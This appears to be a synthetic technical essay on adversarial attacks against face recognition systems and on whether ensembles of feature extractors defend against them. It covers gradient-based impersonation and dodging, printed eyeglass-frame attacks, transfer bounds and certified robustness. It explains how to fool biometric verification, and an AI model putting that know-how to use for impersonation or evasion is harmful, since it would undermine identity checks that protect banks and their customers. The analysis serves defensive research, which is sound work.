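# Adversarial robustness of face recognition through ensembles of feature extractors, and the question of diversity

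## How face recognition works, how it is attacked, and what an ensemble changes

Face recognition is the automatic matching of people from images of their faces. Phones use it to unlock, payment services to approve purchases, and border agencies to check travellers against their passports. A system may compare two images to judge whether they show the same person (verification) or search a database for the person in a single image (identification). Modern systems do both with deep neural networks. Vakhshiteh, Nickabadi and Ramachandra (2020), in *Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition*, date this change to 2014, when DeepFace, a nine-layer network trained on four million photographs, first competed with human performance on a standard test.

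Like other computer vision networks, these networks are vulnerable to adversarial examples, which are images with small changes computed to make a network err while a human viewer notices little or nothing. In face recognition, an adversarial example can make the system accept the wrong person or reject the right one.

One proposed defence is to run several networks on the same face and combine their outputs. If a change computed to mislead one network leaves the others unaffected, the combined output can still be correct. The networks therefore have to differ in which changes mislead them, and using different designs or training data may or may not achieve this.

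### From a photograph to a decision

Suppose a bank customer enrols by sending a photograph and, some weeks later, takes a new one to log in. The software first finds the face in the new photograph, then aligns it by rotating and scaling the picture until the eyes, nose and mouth sit at standard positions. *A comprehensive survey of deep face verification systems adversarial attacks* (Kilany and Mahfouz, 2026) cites a case in which alignment raised the accuracy of FaceNet, a widely used face recognition network, from 98.87% to 99.63%, removing about two-thirds of its errors.

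The aligned crop, often no larger than 112 by 112 pixels, goes into a neural network called the feature extractor, which outputs an embedding. This is a list of numbers, commonly 512, that the software scales to have length one when read as an arrow from the origin. The system has already computed and stored an embedding for the enrolled photograph. *A Tale of Two Errors*, an explainer from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), calls the stored file a template.

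What remains is a comparison of two arrows. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *RobFR*, a benchmark of how well face recognition models withstand attack, write it as a squared distance,

$$D_f(x_1,x_2)=\lVert f(x_1)-f(x_2)\rVert_2^2 ,$$

where $f$ is the extractor and $x_1$ and $x_2$ are the two images. The system accepts the pair as one person when $D_f$ falls below a threshold $\delta$. Many engineers prefer the cosine of the angle $\theta$ between the two embeddings, where a higher value means a closer match. For vectors of length one the choice makes no difference, since $D_f = 2-2\cos\theta$ and any threshold on one scale converts to the other. The public ArcFace model in the benchmark, for instance, has a distance threshold of 1.432, which is a cosine of 0.284, or an angle of about 73 degrees. That looks generous. But arrows pointing in random directions in 512 dimensions almost always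 meet at close to a right angle, so an angle of 73 degrees already means unusual agreement.

At any threshold, the system makes two kinds of error. The false match rate is the share of comparisons between different people that it accepts, and the false non-match rate is the share of comparisons between two images of one person that it rejects. A stricter threshold gives fewer false matches and more false non-matches. NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) require a false match rate of one in 10,000 or better and recommend a false non-match rate under 5%. Both rates depend heavily on the photographs. In the NIST rankings covered by Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm*, one company's algorithm had the fourth-lowest false non-match rate on pairs of mugshots but ranked fourteenth in a category where heads were turned 45 degrees or more.

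Testers measure the false match rate using what NIST calls zero-effort impostors, people who present their own faces and make no attempt to pass as someone else. NIST says the rate does not account for active impersonation, and gives this as a reason for allowing biometrics only alongside a physical authenticator. A false match rate of one in 10,000 therefore does not limit how often a deliberate attacker can succeed. High accuracy also seems to give little protection. The fifteen ordinarily trained models that Yang and colleagues examined were between 98.2% and 99.7% accurate on a standard set of photographs, and the best-known, including ArcFace, did not resist attack substantially better than the rest.

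### How an extractor learns, and which part engineers throw away

The bank's customer almost certainly does not appear in the extractor's training data. *Improving Adversarial Robustness on Face Recognition Systems* (Amada, Kakizaki and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes closed-set classification, where every face belongs to someone on a fixed list, from open-set recognition, where the two images may show anybody. A bank needs open-set recognition because it would otherwise have to retrain the network for each new account. Researchers also test extractors on people absent from the training data. For example, Deng, Guo and colleagues (2018), in *ArcFace*, removed the overlap in people between their training and test sets before testing.

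But engineers usually train an open-set extractor on a closed-set task. (The main alternative trains on triplets, two photographs of one person and one of somebody else, but Amada and colleagues note that its stability depends on how one samples the triplets.) They attach a final layer that sorts the training images by identity. This layer holds one vector of weights, called a class vector, for each person in the training set. One of the training sets Deng and colleagues used has 5.8 million images of about 85,000 people, so the layer contains about 85,000 class vectors of 512 numbers each, or roughly 43.5 million weights.

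The network classifies an image by the angles between its embedding and the class vectors. Training then minimises a loss, a number that is high when the classification is poor. For a single image the ArcFace loss, the best-known of the angular-margin losses, comes to

$$\ell=\log\Bigl(1+\sum_{k\neq y}\exp\bigl(s\,[\cos\theta_k-\cos(\theta_y+m)]\bigr)\Bigr),$$

and training minimises its average over a batch of images. Here $\theta_k$ is the angle between the image's embedding and class vector $k$, and $y$ is the identity of the person actually shown. The constant $s$, which Deng and colleagues set to 64, stretches the cosines so that differences between them count for more. With $m=0$ the formula would be an ordinary classification loss applied to cosines. The margin $m$, set to 0.5 radians or just under 29 degrees, makes the task artificially harder, because the loss treats each embedding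 as if it lay 29 degrees further from the correct class vector than it does. An embedding 30 degrees from its class vector would earn a score of about 55 without the margin and earns about 33 with it. So training keeps pulling the embedding inwards long after the classification is right.

Training moves the embeddings of one person close to that person's class vector and away from everyone else's. The extractor is useful on people outside the training set because their photographs also tend to have embeddings close to others of the same person. In experiments by Deng and colleagues, the angle between an embedding and its own class vector started near 90 degrees, as expected from random starting weights, and ended near 30. The class vector ended about 14 degrees from the centre of the person's embeddings.

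After training, engineers delete the final layer. A deployed verification system has an extractor, stored embeddings and a threshold, but no class vectors, list of training identities or class probabilities. The class vectors determined where on the sphere the extractor sends each face, but the system does not use them at login. Many defences designed for image classifiers act on the outputs that this deletion removes.

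### Altering an image within a budget

An attacker may want to be recognized as a particular other person (impersonation) or to avoid a match with their own enrolled image (dodging). Some papers call dodging "evasion", but Vakhshiteh and colleagues use "evasion" for any attack that alters inputs to a trained model, as opposed to poisoning, which corrupts the training data.

Without a limit on the change, impersonation would be trivial, because the attacker could paste in the victim's photograph. Researchers therefore fix a perturbation budget $\epsilon$. Under the $\ell_\infty$ norm no single pixel value may change by more than $\epsilon$; under the $\ell_2$ norm the limit applies to the square root of the summed squared changes. Yang and colleagues write impersonation as

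$$x^{adv}=\underset{x':\,\lVert x'-x\rVert_p\le\epsilon}{\arg\min}\; D_f(x',x^r),$$

where $x$ is the attacker's own image and $x^r$ an image of the victim. In words: among all images close enough to $x$, find the one whose embedding lies nearest to the victim's. The attack succeeds if the distance drops below $\delta$. For dodging, $x^r$ is another image of the same person and the attacker maximises the distance. The attack success rate is the share of attempts that reach their goal within the budget. One can also turn the measurement round, as Amada and colleagues do, and ask how large a change an attack needs before it succeeds, so that a more robust system is one that demands a larger change.

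Every attack success rate depends on the threshold. Yang and colleagues used the threshold that worked best for each model on their standard photographs, and Amada and colleagues used the one that best balanced the two kinds of error. A bank aiming for one false match in 10,000 would normally set a stricter threshold, which makes impersonation harder and dodging easier. The success rates from these experiments are reasonably useful for comparing models, but they are a poor guide to the absolute risk at a given bank.

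To solve the minimisation, researchers use the gradient, which gives for every pixel value the rate at which the distance would rise or fall if that value changed. The simplest method takes one step and moves every value by $\epsilon$ in the favourable direction. The iterated method takes many smaller steps of size $\alpha$, computes the gradient afresh after each, and clips the image back into the budget when a step overshoots:

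$$x_{t+1}=\mathrm{clip}_{x,\epsilon}\bigl(x_t-\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x D_f(x_t,x^r))\bigr).$$

The minus sign becomes a plus for dodging. Small changes are enough because a colour crop of 112 by 112 pixels holds 37,632 values, and tiny shifts in those values that all move the distance in the same direction add up to a large change.

Computing this gradient requires white-box access, meaning that the attacker knows the architecture and parameters of the attacked model. The attacker does not need the training data or the discarded class vectors. A black-box attacker lacks white-box access but may be able to submit images and observe the outputs. They may also craft the adversarial example on a surrogate, a model they do have, and count on transfer, meaning that the example also works against the attacked model. Black-box attackers differ in how much they know. *FaceSec*, a framework for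 testing face recognition against attackers with different degrees of knowledge, separates knowledge of the training data from knowledge of the architecture, and its experiments found that knowing the architecture is much more valuable. This suggests that ensemble members with the same architecture might be easier to fool together than one would expect from models trained separately.

The standard defence for a single extractor is adversarial training, in which engineers generate adversarial examples during training and teach the model to handle them correctly. Yang and colleagues found it the most robust of the defences they compared, but it reduced accuracy on unaltered faces and required more computation. The members of an ensemble can also be adversarially trained.

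### The eyeglass frames of 2016

Physical attacks, in which the attacker alters their appearance before the camera takes the picture, became a separate research field after 2016. That year, Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues printed patterned eyeglass frames for *Accessorize to a Crime*, and three of the four authors wore them in front of a camera. The attack was white-box, and the recognition models were classifiers, one that distinguished ten people and one that distinguished 143.

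Dodging succeeded in at least 80% of the photographs for every wearer and both models, though one wearer needed larger frames against the ten-person model. Impersonation was more erratic. Each wearer tried to pass for one randomly chosen person per model, and the six attempts succeeded in 100%, 100%, 88%, 87.87%, 16.22% and 16.13% of the photographs. When the researchers also required the model to reach a minimum confidence, the two lowest rates fell to zero and the 87.87% rate fell to 48.48%. All the photographs showed the same three people, standing at a fixed distance in a room without outside windows and keeping a neutral expression. The results show that such attacks are possible, but six pairs of wearer and target are too few to estimate reliably how often a new attacker would succeed.

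Sharif and colleagues attacked a classifier's output by searching for a pattern that would raise the probability of a chosen class, so the target had to be one of the model's classes. An attack on embeddings needs only a photograph of the target, who can be anyone. When Sharif and colleagues altered eyeglass frames digitally, impersonation always succeeded against the two smaller classifiers, but in only 91.67% of attempts against one that recognised 2,622 celebrities. They conjectured that in the larger model the regions belonging to other celebrities lay between some attackers and their targets. Verification has no such regions, only a threshold around one stored embedding. A defence that works by rearranging class probabilities may therefore do nothing for a face extractor. Amada and colleagues met this difficulty when they adapted a defence designed for classifiers.

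When Sharif and colleagues could digitally alter the whole face, they needed to change each pixel by only 1.7 on average, but printing and scanning a pattern introduced an average error of 22.9. A faint change to the whole face would be lost in that error. A physical attack therefore makes a strong change to a small area, such as eyeglass frames, which covered about 6% of the image in most of these trials. Evidence that an ensemble resists faint changes across the whole face does not show how well it would resist a strong change around the eyes.

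*A Survey on Physical Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition Systems* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) covers 40 papers published from 2016 onwards on physical attacks, including those that use stickers, hats, masks, infrared light and projected patterns. *Face De-Identification* (2026), a survey of ways to prevent faces from being recognised, still credits the eyeglass study with setting the pattern for later work.

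### Several extractors, one decision

An ensemble runs several extractors, its members, on the same two images and combines their embeddings, scores or decisions. Amada and colleagues average the members' embeddings and compare the averages by Euclidean distance. An ensemble could instead join the embeddings into one long vector, or average the members' cosine scores. Each member could also accept or reject the pair by its own threshold, with the ensemble accepting if a majority of members accept, or only if all do.

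These rules can give different answers for the same pair of images. Suppose three members each produce embeddings of two numbers, and the cosine threshold is 0.5 throughout. All three place the enrolled image at (1, 0). They place the login photograph at (0.6, 0.8), (0.6, −0.8) and (0, 1) respectively, which gives scores of 0.6, 0.6 and 0.

| Combining rule | Calculation | Decision |
|---|---|---|
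| Average the embeddings | mean login embedding (0.4, 0.33), cosine with (1, 0) is 0.77 | accept |
| Concatenate the embeddings | cosine of the two six-number vectors is 0.40 | reject |
| Average the scores | (0.6 + 0.6 + 0) / 3 = 0.40 | reject |
| Majority vote | two of three scores exceed 0.5 | accept |
| All must accept | one score is 0 | reject |

If the person logging in is an impostor, two of the five rules let them in.

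Concatenating the embeddings always gives the same score as averaging the members' scores. The dot product of the two concatenated vectors is the sum of the members' cosines, and with $K$ members each concatenated vector has length $\sqrt{K}$, so the cosine between them is the mean score. Averaging the embeddings also brings in products between one member's embedding of the first image and another member's embedding of the second. In the example, the 0.8 and the −0.8 cancel, so the average is closer in direction to the enrolled image's embedding than any single member's embedding was.

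Whether such cross-products are meaningful depends on how the extractors were trained. The angular-margin loss contains only angles between embeddings and class vectors, so rotating them all together doesn't change its value. Nothing in the loss therefore makes two separately trained extractors map the same person to the same direction. If their directions are unrelated, the cross-products in 512 dimensions are near zero, and averaging embeddings gives almost the same cosine as averaging scores. But if the extractors share class vectors, the cross-products affect the result, and the two rules differ, as they do in the table.

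Using a threshold of 0.5 for every rule keeps the arithmetic simple, but it would be unfair in an experiment because each rule spreads the scores differently. A fair comparison sets each rule's threshold so that all the rules have the same false match rate. Thresholds also differ between ensemble members. Among the fifteen models of Yang and colleagues, they correspond to cosines from about 0.16 to 0.46, so one model would accept a score of 0.3 and another would reject it. A plain average of raw scores ignores this difference.

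The choice of rule also affects how well the ensemble resists impersonation and dodging. If all members must accept, an impersonator has to fool every one of them, but someone who wants to dodge has to fool only one. This rule can also reject more genuine users than a single member would. Suppose each of three members wrongly rejects 2% of genuine logins. The ensemble then rejects 2% if the members always err on the same photographs and 6% if no two err on the same one, which would exceed the 5% maximum that NIST recommends. Under majority voting among three members, either attacker has to fool two.

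A white-box attacker can attack all the members at once by replacing the distance in the minimisation with the sum of the members' distances, or with whatever quantity the combining rule uses, and following the gradient of that quantity. Researchers call an attack designed with full knowledge of the defence an adaptive attack, and a test without one can make an ensemble look much stronger than it is. A black-box attacker does something similar with surrogate models and hopes the attack transfers to enough members at once.

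In both cases, the ensemble's value depends on whether its members fail on the same altered images. Their separate attack success rates don't measure this overlap. If each of two members falls for 60 out of 100 altered images, a rule that requires both to accept could let through anywhere from 20 to 60 of them.

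## What mathematical analysis says an ensemble can gain

How much the members' failures overlap depends on why an altered image misleads each of them. A simple model of the attack assumes that, within the attacker's budget, each member's score changes in proportion to the change in the image, so its gradient stays constant. This simplification, called linearisation, is wrong in ways that matter, but it shows which quantities the gain depends on.

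### The gain in a linear model

Suppose an impersonator faces a system that averages the scores of $K$ members. On the impersonator's own photograph, every member's score is below the threshold by a margin $m$. We choose units so that each member's gradient $g_i$ has length one, so an image change of Euclidean size 1 raises the score by at most 1. Let $r$ be the cosine between any two members' gradients.

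Defeating a single member costs a change of size $m$, made in the direction of that member's gradient. To defeat the average, the attacker follows the mean gradient $\bar g$, which is shorter than one because the members partly pull in different directions:

$$\lVert\bar g\rVert_2^2=\frac{1}{K^2}\bigl(K+K(K-1)r\bigr)=\frac{1+(K-1)r}{K}.$$

The smallest change that raises the average score by $m$ therefore has size

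$$\lVert\delta\rVert_2=\frac{m}{\lVert\bar g\rVert_2}=m\sqrt{\frac{K}{1+(K-1)r}} .$$

The gain over a single member approaches $1/\sqrt r$ as the number of members $K$ grows, so adding members cannot make up for gradients that point the same way.

| Cosine $r$ | 3 members | 10 members | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.73 | 3.16 | none |
| 0.1 | 1.58 | 2.29 | 3.16 |
| 0.5 | 1.22 | 1.35 | 1.41 |
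| 0.9 | 1.04 | 1.05 | 1.05 |

These gains are modest. Sharif and colleagues' digital attacks succeeded with an average change of 1.7 per pixel on a scale of 255. A gain of 1.73 would raise that to about 2.9, which few people would notice.

The gain looks larger if the attacker knows only one member. A change along that member's gradient raises the average score by $(1+(K-1)r)/K$ per unit, so the attacker needs a change of $K/(1+(K-1)r)$ times $m$, the square of the factor above. With three members and $r=0$, the factor is 3 instead of 1.73. An experimenter who attacks one member at a time and reports the result as the ensemble's robustness will overstate it by this much even in the simplest case.

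*Evaluating Ensemble Robustness Against Adversarial Attacks* (2020) uses the same geometry. Each member's gradient divides the possible changes into a half that lowers that member's confidence in the right answer and a half that raises it. The changes that lower every member's confidence at once form a cone, and the paper rates ensembles by the cone's size, with zero as the ideal. For three members, the cone holds an eighth of all directions at $r=0$, a quarter at $r=0.5$ and 39% at $r=0.9$. But a small cone does not stop a white-box attacker, who can compute the cone's axis instead of picking directions at random.

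For three members with equal pairwise cosines, the cone vanishes only at $r=-0.5$, where the gradients cancel and the formula gives an infinite gain. However, *TRS* (2021), which trains ensembles of image classifiers to have misaligned gradients, aims for perpendicular gradients and avoids opposed ones, on the ground that members with opposed gradients contradict each other and make the ensemble behave erratically.

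The assumption of equal margins also overstates the ensemble's benefit. *Enhancing Certifiable Robustness via a Deep Model Ensemble* (2019) points out that a model's robustness depends on its margin relative to its sensitivity to the input, and that an equal-weight average of a few models need not improve on them. Suppose one member has a margin of 1 and another a margin of 0.2, with perpendicular gradients of length one. The average margin is 0.6 and the mean gradient has length 0.71, so the attacker needs a change of 0.85, compared with 1 for the stronger member alone.

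### Combining rules and pixel limits

The factor also depends on how many members the attacker has to move. To push $j$ members over their thresholds at once, the attacker needs $\sqrt{j/(1+(j-1)r)}$ times $m$. The combining rule sets $j$: if all three must accept, for instance, it is 3 for impersonation and 1 for dodging. At $r=0$ and with the same margin $m$ for both kinds of attacker, the factors are:

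| Rule for three members | Impersonation | Dodging |
|---|---|---|
| Average the scores | 1.73 | 1.73 |
| All must accept | 1.73 | 1 |
| Majority vote | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| Any one suffices | 1 | 1.73 |

In this model, averaging is at least as good as every other rule against both attacks. But the comparison holds the members' thresholds fixed. Designers of a system that requires all members to accept would probably loosen those thresholds to avoid rejecting too many genuine users, which would shrink the margin an impersonator has to overcome.

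Another theory of voting is far more optimistic. *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2025) considers majority votes among models from a Rashomon set, a collection of different models that are about equally accurate. If an attack misleads each model independently and less than half the time, the chance that it misleads the majority falls exponentially with the number of models. For example, an attack that misleads each model 30% of the time would mislead a majority of three 22% of the time and a majority of eleven 8% of the time. If the attack misleads each model more than half the time, adding models makes the vote more likely to fail. At 60% per model, a majority of eleven is misled 75% of the time. The paper has a similar result for weakly correlated models.

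The theorem assumes that the members err independently, which is a plausible approximation when the attacker crafts the image on an unrelated surrogate. But an attacker who knows the members searches for an image that misleads them together, which creates the correlation that the theorem rules out. The linear model is a better guide to that attack. In that model, the size of the perturbation the attacker needs grows only with the square root of $K$, even when the members' gradients are perpendicular.

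All these factors apply to a Euclidean budget. Under a per-pixel limit, the attacker can change every pixel by $\epsilon$ whatever happens to the others, so a linear score can rise by $\epsilon$ times the sum of the absolute values in its gradient. Consider an image of four pixels and two members with gradients

$$g_A=\tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}(1,1,0,0),\qquad g_B=\tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}(0,0,1,1).$$

The two members' gradients have a cosine of 0, and the Euclidean gain is 1.41. But the ensemble gains nothing against an attacker with a separate allowance for each pixel, because the absolute values in the mean gradient add up to $\sqrt2$, as do those in each member's own gradient. The attacker uses the allowance for pixels 1 and 2 against one member and the allowance for pixels 3 and 4 against the other, without exceeding the limit on any pixel. The same holds for any number of members that rely on disjoint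 sets of pixels. For example, an extractor that used only the eyes and another that used only the mouth would be no harder to fool together than separately.

Under a per-pixel limit, an ensemble gains robustness only if fooling its members requires opposite changes to the same pixels. If $g_B$ were $\tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}(1,-1,0,0)$, the cosine would still be 0, but the attacker would need twice the change per pixel. With a cosine of zero, an ensemble may therefore gain nothing, or it may double the per-pixel change an attack needs, or more. For an attacker wearing patterned eyeglass frames, only the gradients inside the frames matter, and these may agree even if the gradients over the whole face do not.

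### Curvature and the limits on transfer

Real extractors are nonlinear, so the gradient at the original photograph may differ substantially from the gradient a short distance away. The iterated attack recomputes the gradient at every step. Two members can therefore have perpendicular gradients at the photograph and still share an adversarial example nearby.

*TRS* deals with this by bounding how often an attack transfers between two classifiers, without assuming that they are linear. It calls a model $\beta$-smooth if the gradient of its loss changes by at most $\beta$ times the distance moved, so $\beta=0$ means a linear model. Let $\overline{S}$ be the highest cosine between the two models' loss gradients at any input, and let $B$ be the greatest length of either gradient. For a targeted attack, which aims at one chosen wrong label, with Euclidean budget $\epsilon$,

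$$\Pr(\text{transfer})\le\frac{\xi_F+\xi_G}{\ell_{\min}-\epsilon B\Bigl(1+\sqrt{\tfrac{1+\overline{S}}{2}}\Bigr)-\beta\epsilon^2},$$

as long as the denominator is positive. Here $\xi_F$ and $\xi_G$ are the two models' average losses on unaltered images. The term $\ell_{\min}$ is the lowest loss that either model assigns to the attacker's target label on an unaltered image, in effect the distance the attacker has to cover.

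The inner square root is the cosine of half the angle between the gradients. It appears because every direction is at least half that angle away from one of them. It is also the reciprocal of the linear model's gain for $K=2$. The new term, $\beta\epsilon^2$, accounts for curvature. For illustration, take average losses of 0.1, $\ell_{\min}=6$ and $\epsilon B=1$. If the models are linear, the bound is 5.0% for parallel gradients and 4.7% for perpendicular ones. With $\beta\epsilon^2=3$, it rises to 20% and 15%, so curvature weakens this guarantee more than misalignment strengthens it.

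Transfer also has a lower bound of the form $C-k\sqrt{1-\underline{S}}$, where $\underline{S}$ is the lowest cosine between the gradients and the positive constants $C$ and $k$ depend on the models' error rates, the strength of the attack and $\beta$. Models with closely aligned gradients must therefore share adversarial examples to some extent. As the models become less smooth, the lower bound falls and the upper bound rises, so the cosine constrains transfer less.

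Perpendicular gradients alone are not enough to make an ensemble robust, because two decision boundaries can zigzag along the same route, with each segment of one at right angles to the nearby segment of the other. Their gradients are then perpendicular almost everywhere, but the boundaries are never far apart, so a change that carries an image well past one also carries it past the other. Something like this seems to happen in practice. In *TRS*'s tests on small colour images, an ensemble trained only for a low cosine between gradients classified 56.1% of images correctly under a one-step attack, but 0.0% under a 50-step attack with half the budget. An ensemble also trained for smoothness classified 50.5% correctly under the same 50-step attack.

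Both bounds use extremes over all possible inputs, so a single input at which the gradients coincide makes $\overline{S}$ equal to 1, whatever the average over a thousand test faces. The theorems show which properties matter, but inserting measured cosines into them does not give a guarantee for a real pair of extractors.

Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, Sundaram and Chandrasekaran (2024), in *LOTOS*, reached what looks like the opposite conclusion about smoothness. They limited the models' Lipschitz constant $L$, which measures how fast outputs can change. If two models' losses both have Lipschitz constant $L$, their average losses on the same adversarial example can differ by at most $2L\epsilon$ plus their difference on unaltered images. A smaller $L$ therefore forces the models to behave more alike under attack. In experiments with three networks of the same design, tightening the limit made each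 network more robust but also made attacks transfer between them more often.

Much of the conflict comes from two definitions of transfer. *TRS* measures the share of all images on which the attack misleads both models, while Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues count only images on which it has already misled the first. Suppose an attack misleads model A on 80 images out of 100, and 40 of those also mislead B. After both models are trained for smoothness, it misleads A on 30 images, and 24 of those also mislead B. Transfer has fallen from 40% to 24% by the first definition and risen from 50% to 80% by the second. The 24% matters to a bank that requires both models to accept, but the 80% indicates that the second model now adds little protection to the first. Training for smoothness may improve the individual models while removing most of the reason for combining them.

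### Diversity, vulnerability and accuracy

Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Model Ensemble in Transferable Adversarial Attack*, approached the matter from the attacker's side. Their attacker crafts an image on several surrogates and relies on transfer. Yao and colleagues define the transferability error as the gap between the expected loss this image causes, across all the models that training might have produced, and the expected loss that the best possible image within the budget would cause. For a squared loss it splits into parts:

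$$\text{transferability error}=L^{*}-\underbrace{(\tilde f-y)^2}_{\text{vulnerability}}-\underbrace{\mathrm{Var}(f)}_{\text{diversity}} .$$

$L^{*}$ is the expected loss on the best possible image, $y$ is the correct output, and $\tilde f$ is the models' average output on the crafted image. The variance measures how far the models' outputs scatter around that average. The attacker wants a small error, so a badly wrong average and a wide scatter both help the defender.

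When an ensemble averages its members' outputs, its squared error equals the members' average squared error minus their diversity, measured as the variance of their outputs. Suppose the correct output is 1 and three members output 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 on an attacked image. Their squared errors are 0.64, 0.25 and 0.04, which average 0.31, and the variance of their outputs is 0.06. The mean output is 0.5, so the ensemble's squared error is 0.25, which is 0.31 minus 0.06. Yao and colleagues present an inequality of the same form and advise defenders to lower the loss under attack, raise diversity, or look for a balance between the two.

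Raising diversity helps only if the members do not get worse. Three members that all output 0.5 also have an ensemble error of 0.25, with no diversity. The scattered ensemble is more diverse only because its members are worse on average, by the same 0.06 that averaging removes. The variance also cannot exceed the members' average error, because the ensemble's error cannot be negative. Members that all stay close to the right answer under attack therefore cannot differ much from one another.

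Accuracy on ordinary images may also restrict diversity. Yao and colleagues restate a lemma from *TRS* about two classifiers that each err on at most a share $\eta$ of unaltered inputs. If the statistical distance between attacked and unaltered inputs is at most $\rho$, the two classifiers disagree on at most $2\eta+\rho$ of the attacked inputs. Face verification can be treated as classifying image pairs into two classes. The most accurate models in the RobFR benchmark err on about 0.3% of pairs, so $2\eta$ is about 0.6%, and two such models can disagree much more often than that only if $\rho$ is large. The bound may be loose in practice, because adversarial examples look normal to people but may be statistically very unlike photographs. In that case $\rho$ is close to 1 and the lemma permits any amount of disagreement.

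Yao and colleagues trained 54 small networks on standard sets of digits, clothing and everyday objects and used them as surrogates. As the attack proceeded, the variance of the surrogates' outputs, a measure of their diversity, was about ten times smaller than the loss. In the tests on everyday objects with up to 18 surrogates, it was about a hundred times smaller. This suggests that a defender who only maximises disagreement between outputs is targeting the smaller of the two terms. It does not show that misaligned gradients are useless, because the variance does not measure how gradients align.

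The same paper bounds the transferability error by quantities that shrink as the attacker uses more surrogates and the surrogates depend less on each other, so diversity helps attackers as well as defenders. However, the bound is too loose to give numerical information about ensembles of three or ten surrogates. Even if the surrogates are fully independent, with a loss of at most 1 and 95% confidence, one of the bound's terms stays above 1 until the attacker has about 170 surrogates. Attack designers also disagree about diversity. Yao and colleagues describe some who diversify their surrogates to improve transfer and others who reduce the differences between the surrogates' gradients for the same purpose.

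### Certificates from random noise

A certificate guarantees that no change below a given size, found by any method, will alter the answer. This is stronger than the results so far, which concern what an attacker should find difficult. The usual way to obtain a certificate for a large network is randomised smoothing, which *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) put into its standard form. The system makes many copies of the image, adds random Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ to each, runs the network on all of them and returns the most common answer. A small change to the image shifts the distribution of noisy copies only slightly, so it can change only a limited share of the network's answers.

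Let $P_A$ be a lower confidence limit on the share of votes for the winning answer. If every other answer together gets at most $1-P_A$, the certified radius is

$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\bigl(\Phi^{-1}(P_A)-\Phi^{-1}(1-P_A)\bigr)=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(P_A),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations of the normal distribution. With $\sigma=0.5$, a 90% share certifies a radius of 0.64 and a 99% share certifies 1.16. If $P_A$ does not exceed one half, the system abstains. More noise allows a larger radius but makes the images harder to recognise.

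The linear model also predicts the gain from using an ensemble as the base network. Noise moves a single member's score with standard deviation $\sigma$, so $P_A=\Phi(m/\sigma)$ and the certified radius is exactly $m$. Averaging $K$ members reduces the standard deviation to $\sigma\lVert\bar g\rVert_2$, and the radius grows by the familiar factor $\sqrt{K/(1+(K-1)r)}$. The cosine $r$ is also the correlation between the changes that the same noise causes in two members' scores. *Promoting Robustness of Randomized Smoothing* (2023) gives a more general analysis in which mixing members from different training methods reduces variance and so enlarges the radius. According to *Multi-head Ensemble of Smoothed Classifiers for Certified Robustness* (2022), earlier theoretical work identified diverse gradients and large confidence margins as the conditions for a certifiably robust ensemble, which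 correspond to a low $r$ and a high $m$ in the linear formula.

In *CEAR*, Sadig, Maleki and colleagues (2026) certified the robustness of ensembles of five image classifiers. They trained each member with a different amount of noise and on softened labels from a teacher network, and gave more weight to members with higher certified accuracy. They compared these ensembles with a single smoothed network and with SWEEN, the weighted ensemble from *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Smoothed Weighted Ensembling* (2020). The table gives the percentage of CIFAR-10 images that each method classified correctly with a certified radius of at least $R$. CIFAR-10 is a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes.

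| Noise and radius | Single network | SWEEN | CEAR, weighted vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\sigma=0.25$, $R=0$ | 76 | 77 | 76 |
| $\sigma=0.25$, $R=0.5$ | 37 | 46 | 49 |
| $\sigma=0.25$, $R=0.75$ | 22 | 30 | 36 |
| $\sigma=1$, $R=0$ | 42 | 43 | 47 |
| $\sigma=1$, $R=1$ | 11 | 16 | 20 |
| $\sigma=1$, $R=1.5$ | 6 | 9 | 15 |

On TinyImageNet, a harder set with many more classes, the three methods certified 13%, 18% and 26% at a radius of 0.3 with $\sigma=0.125$.

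One can express the gain as the ratio of the radii at which CEAR and the single network certify similar shares of images. At $\sigma=0.25$, CEAR certified 36% of images at radius 0.75 and the single network certified 37% at radius 0.5, a ratio of 1.5. Similar comparisons give about 1.25 at $\sigma=0.5$ and 2 at $\sigma=1$. All three are below $\sqrt5\approx2.24$, the linear model's limit for five members with perpendicular gradients. Some of the gain presumably comes from the changed training rather than from having five members, since SWEEN gained less.

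CEAR's results also give weak evidence of the trade-off between diversity and accuracy. With voting based instead on the geometric median of the members' outputs, varying the noise between members reduced certified accuracy from 79% to 72% at radius 0 and raised it from 31% to 33% at radius 0.75 ($\sigma=0.25$).

Sadig and colleagues also measured actual attacks. On CIFAR-10, with changes limited to 0.03 per pixel, the attack success rate was 96.56% for the single network, 60.10% for SWEEN and 46.00% for CEAR. This comparison favours the ensembles, because the attacks on them targeted one member at a time, while those on the single network targeted it directly. A joint attack on all five members could well succeed more often. The certified figures avoid this problem because they hold against every attack within the radius.

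The changes they cover are very small. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a radius of 0.5 spread evenly over the 37,632 values of an aligned face crop allows each value to change by about 0.7 on the 0–255 scale. If the change is confined to eyeglass frames, which cover 6% of the image, each value can change by about 2.7, far less than the printing and scanning error of 22.9.

### Certificates for comparing embeddings

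CEAR certifies closed-set classifiers, whereas face verification compares embeddings. Several groups have extended smoothing to embeddings. Pautov, Kuznetsova and colleagues (2022), in *Smoothed Embeddings for Certified Few-Shot Learning*, averaged the embeddings of many noisy copies of an image. They proved that, for any network whose embeddings have length one, an image change of size $\lVert\delta\rVert_2$ moves the averaged embedding by at most $\sqrt{2/(\pi\sigma^2)}\,\lVert\delta\rVert_2$, or roughly $0.8\lVert\delta\rVert_2/\sigma$. They used this bound to certify which class average an embedding is nearest to, for classes absent from training. Their test images showed birds and everyday objects.

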